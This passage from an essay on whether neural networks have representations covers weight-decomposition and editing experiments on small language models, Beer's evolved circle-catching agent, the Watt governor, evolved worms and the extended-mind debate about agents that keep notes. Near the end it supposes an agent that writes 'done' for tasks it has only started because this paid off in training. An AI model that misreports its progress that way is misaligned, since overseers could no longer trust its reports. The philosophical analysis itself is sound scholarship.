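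Six components, almost all from these two paths, produce "her" with a probability of 89.5% when every other component is off. They also produce it after "The lady lost". But they do better than the full model, which is a reason to doubt that they are the whole circuit. When an optimiser turns on the most harmful combination of the other components, the probability falls below 0.05%. The same kind of attack on the 150-component version reduces it only to 44.3%. The six components can raise the probability of "her" but can't suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are too small for the same reason.

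For "The prince lost his crown", the researchers found 160 components, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence, but the path that carries femaleness was missing. When they ran the princess sentence on the six-component version of the prince circuit, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it predicts "his" by default.

These influences are local estimates for particular sentences. They show where information flows but not exactly how each component transforms its input, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

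### Editing components by hand

The researchers also used a component to change how the model completes emoticons. In one third-layer table, six components respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and redirected its output towards the letter "o", so that a colon would begin a surprised face:

W′ = W − vᵀ(u + αo)

Here o is a direction of length 1 that raises the letter's probability, and α is the strength of the edit. The sign is negative because x·v is negative when this component is active.

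The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning with only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they picked the task because it seemed to have its own components. The result is still useful evidence because they predicted the effect of the change from what the component reads and writes, without training on examples of the new behaviour.

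Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit using a targeted version of the method, which decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. A remainder, which handles everything else, is always on for other text, but during training an optimiser removes it from the chosen inputs in whatever way does the most damage. The components must therefore process the chosen inputs without the remainder, and they must not disrupt the processing of other text.

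They applied this to two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". On the four-layer model, they ran the method twice with different seeds and got very similar components, and the read directions matched especially closely. In a 12-layer model, they found 248 components, some of which mattered for only one of the two lines. Removing those components stopped the model from completing that line and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged. Swapping the write directions of two pairs of components made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", again with few side effects. When they decomposed the model using only the two lines, removing any of the components did widespread damage.

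This comes closer than ROME to removing an old item rather than overriding it. But Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that a model may have redundant mechanisms for the same task, some of which could be hidden in the remainder. They also call the two completions relatively easy targets, because they are short memorised sequences. The results don't show that the same method could remove the model's knowledge that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

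The targeted method also extracted 1,638 components that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, from the four-layer model. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. When run by themselves, the components predicted CSS much as the full model did but failed on other languages, often repeating "the" in English. Many of them also matter for other text, so the researchers couldn't remove all 1,638 without damaging the model's other abilities.

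### Larger models

Only about 28 million of the small model's weights lie outside the tables for tokens, and leading language models are several orders of magnitude larger. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) changed the method to decompose Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion weights. They learn a list of sparse features from the activations, much as an autoencoder does, and pair each feature with one component of the weights, which is on only when that feature is active. They train the components against the output of the table being decomposed, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

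They decomposed one table in each of three models and tested how easy the components were to interpret. They gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For the table from Gemma-2-2B, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time with components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than guessing.

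Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results. Their components are easier to understand, but there is less reason to think that the model uses exactly these parts. Tying weight components to sparse features may also make the components unstable, because autoencoder features are unstable.

### Ramsey's job-description challenge

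In a 2007 book, William Ramsey, who co-wrote the 1990 argument against beliefs, raised a more general problem that he called the job-description challenge. He argued that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain how it functions as one inside the system. Causing the right behaviour isn't enough, since many things do that without representing anything.

*Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a summary of Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered*, lists the four notions of representation he considers. He accepts that a subsystem's input and output states can be representations. For example, a device that calculates a total price may contain an adder, and nobody can explain what the adder contributes without treating its states as numbers. He also accepts that states can be representations when a system uses them as a model, the way a traveller uses a map. According to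 a review of the book, he thinks many classical programs contain such models, and that treating their states as representations explains how the programs solve problems.

Ramsey rejects the other two notions, which are the ones people most often apply to neural networks. One counts a state as a representation if it reliably responds to a condition and passes on an effect. He argues that such states are more like relay switches than representations. The other is tacit representation, on which a network's weights represent what it has learned even though no particular state carries any particular item. He thinks this means only that the weights dispose the network to respond in certain ways. A rubber ball's structure also disposes it to bounce, without the ball representing bouncing.

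Parameter decomposition weakens one part of this argument. If a component for "numpy" can be removed or redirected without affecting "pandas", that knowledge has its own vehicle and so isn't tacit in that sense. But isolating a disposition doesn't make it a representation. A mechanic can remove one spring from an engine and predict exactly what will stop working, but the spring doesn't represent anything. The second assumption of the classical view could therefore hold for a network's weights while the fourth fails.

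The hand edits don't help much with this. In *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (2025), Drayson argues that scientists can't establish that a state is a representation just by manipulating it. The swapped completions show that the components exist and have the expected effects, but a relay theory predicts both.

### Is "female" a content or a causal link?

Krakauer and Ramsey apply the same doubt to current neuroscience in their argument about causal mediators. They criticize a framework that Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) set out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. Researchers using this framework ask whether a neural response is sensitive to a feature, whether it is specific to that feature and invariant to others, and whether it has a function downstream.

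The path from "princess" to "her" does only moderately well by these standards. It is sensitive to words for women, and removing its last component changes the prediction. But a first-layer component on the path isn't specific, because it also responds in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. A defender of mediators can also describe the whole path without mentioning women, by saying that "princess" activates one component, which activates another, which makes "her" a more likely prediction.

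That description would need a new entry for "lady". Someone who thinks the path represents femaleness would instead expect the same six components to work for both words. Geiger and colleagues suggest that talk of representation is most useful for this kind of generalisation. But the mediator theorist can also generalise, by saying that the path responds to a class of words. The two sides then disagree about whether anything makes that class the correct one.

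Training is the obvious candidate, and the way it changes weights makes the point concrete. For a table with input x, one step of ordinary training changes the weights by

ΔW = −η xᵀδ

where η is the step size and δ shows how much the penalty would rise if each output rose slightly. The change is itself an outer product. Suppose x has two entries, one for female and one for royal, so "princess" is (1, 1) and "prince" is (0, 1). The outputs are scores for "her" and "his". If the table starts at zero, both pronouns are equally likely, and with a suitable step size the two sentences contribute:

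"The princess lost her crown": (1, 1)ᵀ(1, −1)  
"The prince lost his crown": (0, 1)ᵀ(−1, 1)  
sum: (1, 0)ᵀ(1, −1)

The links from "royal" cancel out, leaving one component that depends only on the female entry and raises "her" over "his". For "prince", this component leaves "her" and "his" tied, and a default for "his" would break the tie.

On a selection-based theory, this history gives the component a function. Training kept it because words for women go with "her", so it malfunctions if it responds to a word for a man. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* reports wide agreement among philosophers that content depends on both causal relations and functions of this kind, although the details are disputed.

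The real circuit is harder to interpret than the example. The first-layer component's response to scientific text may be an error, or it may help the model predict something else. If it does help, training selected both responses, and no penalty rules out a content such as "female or scientific". Selection also can't separate "this word refers to a woman" from "this word is often followed by 'her'", because the second property was just as useful during training. A selection theorist can therefore say that the component has a function, but not yet what it represents.

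It also matters whether the supposed vehicle is the weight component or the activation it produces. The component is there whatever the text is about, so it can't represent that a particular sentence mentions a woman. At most it has a general content, such as "words for women go with 'her'". A classical theorist could treat that as a rule the model follows without representing it, and count only the activation as a representation. This reading is more plausible, because the activation carries information about "princess" to a position where that word is no longer the input.

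Krakauer and Ramsey would ask how later computations use that activation. The model's handling of brackets is better evidence on this than its handling of pronouns. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 54.7%. Removing two feed-forward components reduces this to 4.6%, and much of the probability moves to other closing marks, such as ")". The components therefore help to determine which kind of bracket to close, while other parts of the model still register that something is open. Attention in the third layer also seems to use information from the second layer to search for the opening bracket. A state that guides a further search looks less like a relay than one that only makes the next word more likely.

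Zina Ward, whose work Sprevak and Fallon also summarise, proposes a related standard for states that direct behaviour, such as motor commands. Such a state is more than a trigger only if it is in some sense separable from any one behaviour. The last component on the princess path clearly affects the model's prediction of "her", but that effect alone doesn't meet Ward's standard.

In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think it is too early to rule out simple detectors as representations, as Ramsey does, because scientists don't yet know which properties will explain cognition. That is a good reason to keep investigating the princess path, but not to conclude that it represents anything. A more informative experiment would change the activation that carries femaleness and test predictions other than "her". If the same change affected whether the model later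 predicted "daughter" or "son" for the princess, and whether it predicted that she would become a queen or a king, a single content would explain effects that the mediator theorist has to list separately. If only the pronoun changed, "causal mediator" would be the better description.

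## Agents whose behaviour depends on body, world or written notes

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a network received inputs chosen by someone else, and its output didn't affect its next input. The assumption that vehicles are internal is harder to defend when a system's actions change what it receives next. For example, someone who can't make out what is on a high shelf steps back and looks again, and the step is part of the explanation of what they see. Embodied theorists think most cognition is like this, and some conclude that it involves no vehicles.

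### An agent that catches circles

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a simulated agent small enough to study completely. Its circular body is 30 units wide and moves left or right while objects fall from above. It has to catch circles, also 30 units wide, and avoid diamonds, about 42 units wide. Its eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees. Each ray that hits an object excites its own sensory neuron, more strongly the closer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interconnected interneurons, which drive two motor neurons that push the body in opposite directions.

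Each neuron follows the equation

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here sᵢ is the neuron's state, τᵢ determines how slowly it changes, wⱼᵢ is the weight from neuron j, and Iᵢ is any input from a ray. The constants g and θ adjust each neuron's sensitivity, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Unlike the units in NETtalk, these neurons have states that carry over from one moment to the next. For example, a single neuron with no connections, a τ of 1 and a steady input of 1 will have a state of 0.63 after one unit of time if it started at 0, and 1.37 if it started at 2. If a motor pushed the agent left when the state was below 1 and right when it was above 1, the same input would move the agent in opposite directions depending on the neuron's starting state.

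Beer set the weights and other constants by simulated evolution, which made random changes and kept those that improved the score. An agent scored well if it ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. Seven of 14 runs produced agents that averaged over 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used during evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones.

This agent first centres an object in its field of view and then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent is directly underneath. If it is a diamond, the agent moves far away. Beer tested other shapes and found that the agent relies mainly on width, with a dividing line at about 33 units. It also mistakenly catches many objects about 40 units wide, even though it avoids some narrower ones.

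### Where the discrimination happens

To find out when the agent decides, Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. The agent was largely committed to catching a circle during its first sweep, uncommitted during later ones, and committed again each time it reversed direction. Swapping the object stopped making a difference only near the end of the fall.

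The agent's response also depends on distance. When Beer held objects still at a distance of 75, the agent centred circles and avoided diamonds, but at a distance of 50 it did the opposite. This reversal causes no trouble in normal trials, because by the time the object is that close, the agent is already under the circle or well away from the diamond.

Beer found no neuron that detects circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons stands for width. He concluded that the network by itself doesn't "know" the difference between the two shapes. On his account, the discrimination belongs to a larger system with 16 variables: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Evolution selected for the final distance between agent and object, which is a property of that whole system.

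His best evidence is his explanation of the strange mistake. He plotted each trial as a path through three of the variables: the object's two coordinates and the output of one interneuron. The paths form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for objects that start on the right, and the bundles wind around each other. For circles, they collide on the midline, so the agent ends up underneath. As the object gets wider, the bundles unwind and miss each other, but at a width of about 40 they collide at their third crossing. This explains the mistake, whereas saying that the agent misrepresents these objects as circles would only redescribe it. Beer also correctly predicted from this analysis that briefly disabling one connection at a crucial moment would make the agent avoid a circle.

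Clark's *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* called Beer's paper a "tour de force" of dynamical modelling. But Beer's failure to find representations is weaker evidence than his success in explaining behaviour, because he looked for categories people would use, such as circles, corners and width. The Othello network seemed to have no linear representation of the board when researchers looked for black and white, but it turned out to have a very clear one for "mine" and "yours". Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that networks have contents that don't match human concepts at all, because their training is so unlike human experience.

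The swaps also changed only the object. A more informative experiment would leave the object alone and copy the states of all the neurons from a diamond trial into a circle trial, at a moment when the body is in the same place in both. If the agent then avoided the circle, its neurons would carry the result of the earlier sweeps. The researcher could also move the body and leave the neurons alone. Beer notes that the agent avoids any object far enough to one side, so once it has started to move away from a diamond, its position may keep it moving away. If only moving the body affected the outcome, the agent would have no internal vehicle for its decision, even though an observer could infer the decision from its position.

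### The Watt governor

Tim van Gelder made a related argument in the 1990s from James Watt's centrifugal governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. The governor has a spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel. As the spindle speeds up, two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

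An engineer could also solve the problem with a computer that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. That device would use representations in an obvious way. Van Gelder argued that the governor doesn't, although the angle of its arms varies with the engine's speed. At a steady speed,

cos(angle) = 9.8 / (l × ω²)

where l is the length of the arms in metres and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms of 0.4 metres settle at about 47 degrees when ω is 6 and at 60 degrees when it is 7. But if the engine suddenly speeds up from 6 to 7, the arms are still at 47 degrees for a moment. The speed is changing the angle while the angle, through the valve, is changing the speed. Van Gelder thought the notion of one thing standing for another was too crude to describe this mutual influence, and he suggested that cognition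 might work in the same way.

William Bechtel disagreed in a 1998 paper, *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. He argued that the arm angle does stand in for the speed, since the valve can respond to the speed only through the arms. In a 2015 blog post, *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)*, a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument wrote that Bechtel had partly persuaded them.

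The lag that van Gelder emphasised supports Bechtel. When the arms are at 47 degrees and ω is already 7, the arms are out of date, and a state that can be out of date looks like one that can be wrong. If a thermostat's metal strip has a little content because someone selected it for carrying information about temperature, the governor's arms have a little for the same reason. However, one can also rewrite the governor's equations as those of a device that predicts the engine's behaviour and reduces its own errors. The machine is the same under either description, as a deflationist would expect.

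Bechtel thought the deeper disagreement between dynamicists and other cognitive scientists was about explanation. Most cognitive scientists explain a capacity by dividing a system into parts and saying what each part does, whereas Beer uses bundles of paths to explain the agent's mistake without assigning a function to any part. Bechtel considered the two kinds of explanation compatible. Beer's own work supports this view, because after describing the whole system, he separated the agent from its environment and studied what individual interneurons contribute.

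### Objects that are absent

Beer's agent always has the object in view, and the governor is always connected to the engine. In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that such cases are too easy. In Facchin's reconstruction of their argument, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, a task is "representation-hungry" if its target is absent or abstract. An absent target, such as tomorrow morning's coffee, sends no signal that could guide behaviour. An abstract target, such as the things that belong to the pope, sends signals that have little in common. Macaques, for example, avoid fights with monkeys they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, who may come to those monkeys' aid. They do so long after the grooming has ended, so something in them apparently has to preserve what they saw.

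Clark and Toribio claimed that nobody had yet explained such behaviour without representations, and that the success of simple robots was no reason to think anyone would. They did not claim that the behaviour is impossible without representations.

Beer accepts that this criticism is partly right, but argues that behaviour directed at absent things requires only internal state. An agent whose state depends on its past can respond differently to the same scene and can prepare for events that haven't happened. Nearly every physical system has internal state, including a hinge that squeaks because it was left out in the rain. He is right that state alone isn't representation. The macaque's state is more interesting than the hinge's because it affects how the macaque behaves towards a particular rival, depending on what that rival did.

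Facchin, who rejects representations, replies instead that the challenge wrongly presupposes that the information an agent needs is usually missing from its surroundings. He adds that even if this presupposition were true, representationalists would have to concede, on their own assumptions, that their opponents had already met the challenge. The first point is plausible for a shopper who has a list and doesn't need to remember what to buy, but the list is itself a representation. Facchin notes that nobody on his side denies that public representations such as signs and paintings exist, so this example would only move the representation out of the shopper's head.

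### Worms with and without memory

Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin, in *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, used Beer's strategy of studying the simplest cases and reached the opposite conclusion. Their case is chemotaxis, in which an animal finds food by following a chemical to where it is most concentrated. An animal with a sensor on each side can turn towards the stronger signal. The nematode worm *C. elegans* can't do this, because its two head sensors are too close together to register a useful difference. It has to compare present and past concentrations to tell whether the concentration is rising as it moves. Because the worm can no longer sense the past concentration, Mandik and colleagues count the task as representation-hungry.

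They discuss an earlier model by Thomas Ferrée and Shawn Lockery, who optimised a five-neuron network for the task and extracted the rule it follows:

turning rate = b + a₀C + a₁ dC/dt + a₂ d²C/dt² + …

C is the concentration, and b and the a's are constants. With only b and the term for C, the simulated worm went in circles. Adding the term for the rate of change, dC/dt, was enough for it to find the peak. Mandik and colleagues object that the rule describes what the network computes but not how. They suspected that the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, carry a signal about the earlier concentration.

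To test this, they evolved simulated worms with three kinds of steering network. One had a sensor and recurrent connections, one had a sensor but passed signals only forwards, and one had recurrent connections but no sensor. They evolved four populations of each kind for 240 million time steps, selecting worms for the total distance travelled before running out of energy. Food extended a worm's life. Worms with both a sensor and recurrent connections learned to find food. Worms with a sensor but no recurrent connections did no better than worms without a sensor.

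Mandik and colleagues conclude that the recurrent signals represent the past concentration. They also hold that a vehicle must both carry information about what it represents and have a range of possible states that mirrors the possible states of that thing, as taller columns of mercury correspond to higher temperatures. They think the second condition is easy to meet, because it is hard to see how evolution could produce a signal for one concentration without also producing stronger signals for higher ones.

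The experiment shows that the worm needs a trace of the past, which van Gelder's governor doesn't need. It doesn't yet show that the trace has the content they assign to it, because removing the recurrent connections removes every kind of internal memory at once. Swapping one recurrent signal for another would be better evidence. Suppose the concentration is now 5 and the worm keeps going because its recurrent signal is the one that normally follows a concentration of 4. A researcher could replace this signal with the one that normally follows a concentration of 6. If the signal represents the past concentration, the worm should now turn, as though the food were behind it.

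### Measuring what memory adds

*The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks* proposes a way to measure how much an agent represents. The idea is to count the information that its internal states carry about the environment beyond what its sensors provide at that moment:

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

E is the feature of the environment, S the sensor readings and M the rest of the agent's internal states. H is uncertainty, as in Harding's first test. If a falling object is equally likely to be large or small and is out of sight, an internal state that reliably differs between the two cases gives R = 1 bit. A state that merely copies the sensors gives R = 0. In simulations, R grew as agents evolved over thousands of generations. This is evidence against the suggestion that selection for successful behaviour tends to produce agents without internal traces of their surroundings.

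But R can be high even if the internal state carries no information by itself. Suppose that M and S are each 0 or 1 at random, and that the object is large exactly when they match. M alone carries no information about the object's size, but M and S together determine it, so R is 1 bit. The pair could still be an internal vehicle, since both are inside the agent. Beer claims that internal states must also be combined with the state of the body and the environment. One could test this in his agent by measuring how much information the neurons carry about an object's width, first by themselves and then together with the object's position. If adding the position greatly increased the information, no state of the network alone would be a good candidate for the vehicle.

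R also measures only information, so a high value passes the first of Harding's three tests and leaves the other two open.

Where an agent's network stores information about the environment depends on the kind of network. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami compared two kinds of recurrent neural network with Markov Brains, which are evolved networks of small logic gates (*The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, 2018). The Markov Brains stored the information in a few nodes, while the neural networks "smeared" it over all of them, which made them more vulnerable to noise. So acting in a world doesn't by itself favour either separable or distributed vehicles.

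### No vehicles, or vehicles outside

Beer and van Gelder suggest that some intelligent behaviour involves no vehicles. According to vehicle externalism, by contrast, there are vehicles, and some of them extend beyond the body. The two views are easy to confuse because on both, what happens inside the head doesn't fully explain behaviour, but they can't both be true of the same state. A third, much weaker claim, which Mendes Gonçalves treats as "embedded" cognition, is that the surroundings help to cause cognition. Internalists can accept that, as well as Shea's view that the surroundings help to determine which internal states count as the same vehicle.

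The best-known argument for vehicle externalism comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They didn't extend this to every useful book, because Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily, trusts its contents without checking, and put the information there because he had accepted it.

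Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that this confuses being causally coupled to a process with being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the room's temperature, but the expansion happens in the strip, not in the room. Similarly, Otto's thinking may depend on his notebook without taking place in it. They also hold that cognition requires content that doesn't derive from anyone's conventions, whereas the words in the notebook have their meaning only through the conventions of English speakers.

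The objection is correct that coupling alone never shows that one thing is part of another. But Clark and Chalmers rely on the notebook's role, not on coupling alone. Clark has also answered the second point: a person can picture a Venn diagram, whose meaning is conventional, and the picture is surely part of their thinking. Adams and Aizawa could say that the person's understanding of the diagram has the original content. Then they would have to explain why that understanding makes the imagined diagram part of thinking but doesn't do the same for the notebook.

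Another argument for internalism is that people can think about things that aren't there, so the vehicles of thought must be inside them. Hurley pointed out that this assumes the same thought always has the same kind of vehicle. Someone who works out a geometrical proof on paper may use vehicles that include the paper, and someone who does the same proof in imagination may use only internal ones.

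Her rule for finding a vehicle's boundary also helps with Otto. The rule sets aside whatever explains why he can have thoughts of that type at all, such as his upbringing and his ability to read, and the notebook entry is still part of what explains this trip to 53rd Street. The rule doesn't help with Beer's agent. If the vehicle for "circle" included the falling circle, it couldn't occur when the object was a diamond, so the agent could never mistake a diamond for a circle. Beer's agent is therefore a better example for the view that there are no vehicles than for the view that vehicles extend outside the agent.

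Some philosophers, following Fred Dretske, hold that a system is intelligent only if the content of its internal states helps to explain what it does. A 2025 paper in *Synthese* discusses this view in connection with language models, which may call for a revised concept of intelligence. If Beer is right about his agent, the view implies that the agent isn't intelligent, no matter how well it catches circles. A vehicle externalist could keep most of the view by dropping the requirement that the states be internal.

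### Robots that learn by acting

Coelho Mollo and Millière mention two recent families of robot models, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these models on images, language, readings of the robot's posture, movement sequences and task descriptions. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection-based account, this training makes at least some of the models' internal states good candidates for having content. A critic who favours embodied cognition could say that the same training encourages a model to rely on continuous contact with its surroundings, as Beer's agent does, so that it needs no vehicles.

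An experiment with a hidden object could help to decide between them:

1. Let the robot watch someone put a cup behind the left of two boxes.
2. Move its arm and camera back to a neutral position.
3. Replace its activations with those from a run in which the cup went behind the right box.
4. Ask it to fetch the cup, and see which box it reaches behind.

If a robot reaches behind the correct box for a hidden cup even after someone resets its posture, its activations contain a vehicle for the cup's location. The reset matters because the robot could otherwise keep track of the cup by leaving its camera pointed at the correct box. If the robot normally succeeds but fails whenever its posture is reset, its body has been storing the location. A researcher who examined only the activations for memory would then find none, although the current camera image might reveal the location at every moment.

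If the no-vehicle claim is right about robots, interpretability researchers could also misinterpret what they do find. Suppose a robot's record of a cup's position moves halfway to the true position with each new image. An edit that shifts the record by 8 cm leaves an error of 4 cm after one image, 2 cm after two and 1 cm after three. A test on a single image would show the full 8 cm shift, even if the robot's hand ended up in almost the same place. Researchers should therefore repeat each intervention while the robot is free to act. If a direction stands for the cup's position, its effects should make sense across many distances and postures. If they vary as much as the responses of Beer's agent at distances of 75 and 50, researchers may be able to predict more from a map of the whole system's paths than from any list of representational contents.

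### Agents that work from notes

Language-model agents are closer to Otto. Many now search documents, run programs and write notes for themselves, and those notes may be all that connects one session to the next. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what carries the content in such a system. It could be the model, the temporary state of all the software around it, a planning component or the repeated use of tools over time.

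Interchange interventions can answer part of this question. Imagine two copies of one model, each designing a website. One client wants blue and the other wants green, and each copy writes its client's choice in a file. The researcher swaps either the files or the activations at different times. The expected effects on the colour that each agent uses are as follows:

| Time of the swap | Swapping the files | Swapping the activations |
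|---|---|---|
| Same session, file not consulted | No effect | Colour changes |
| New session, before reading the file | Colour changes | No effect |
| New session, after reading the file | No effect | Colour changes |

In the second row, a complete description of the model would contain nothing about the client's choice, even though the agent is about to act on it. If vehicle externalism is right, interpretability would miss this kind of representation, but researchers can easily fix that by recording the files as well.

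The results don't prove that the file is part of the agent's mind. A traveller who follows a road sign would also go the wrong way if someone swapped the signs, and nobody thinks the sign was one of the traveller's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers's conditions suggest a further test, which is to plant a note that conflicts with something the agent can easily check. An agent that acts on the note without checking treats it as Otto treats his notebook, while one that looks for confirmation treats it as outside evidence. Even if the agent doesn't check, Adams and Aizawa could say that it merely trusts the note. Experiments can show which parts of the system an explanation needs, but whether those parts belong to the thinker depends partly on where we draw the boundary. The skin is an obvious boundary for a person, but a model may not have an equally obvious one, because its activations and notes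 may be in the same computer's memory.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their content in different ways, which fits this example better than choosing a single bearer of content. The agent's ability to read English is stored in its weights. The client's choice is stored in the file between sessions and in the activations while the agent works. The file's content comes from English, as Adams and Aizawa would insist, but training could give the notes a second content. If an agent wrote "done" for tasks it had only started, and this worked well in training, its notes would be false in English but would still do what training selected them for. One way to test whether an agent relies on the ordinary English meaning would be to replace "done" with "finished", since an agent that does should act the same on either word.

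Written reasoning is a similar case on a shorter timescale. When a model writes out a calculation, each word it writes becomes part of its next input. Later words never change the vectors for earlier ones in such a model, so the weights and the complete text are enough to recreate all of its activations. The text could therefore serve as the model's whole memory from one word to the next, although the activations contain the results of processing that text.

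A researcher can test whether a model uses what it has written by changing the text. Suppose that a model multiplying 17 by 24 writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. The researcher changes 340 to 350 and lets the model continue. If it answers 418, it used the written number. If it answers 408, it either corrected the mistake or never needed the written step. Models also reason without writing their reasoning down, so a readable chain of steps doesn't show that the written steps are the vehicles.

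If notes and written steps count as vehicles, they fit the classical view much better than anything inside the network, although Fodor expected such sentence-like vehicles to be inside the thinker. They are separate expressions made of symbols, and the agent can create, copy, change and delete them one at a time, much as Newell and Simon required of a physical symbol system. They also meet Fodor and McLaughlin's strict demand that the parts be present in the whole, since the sentence "the client wants blue" contains the word "blue".
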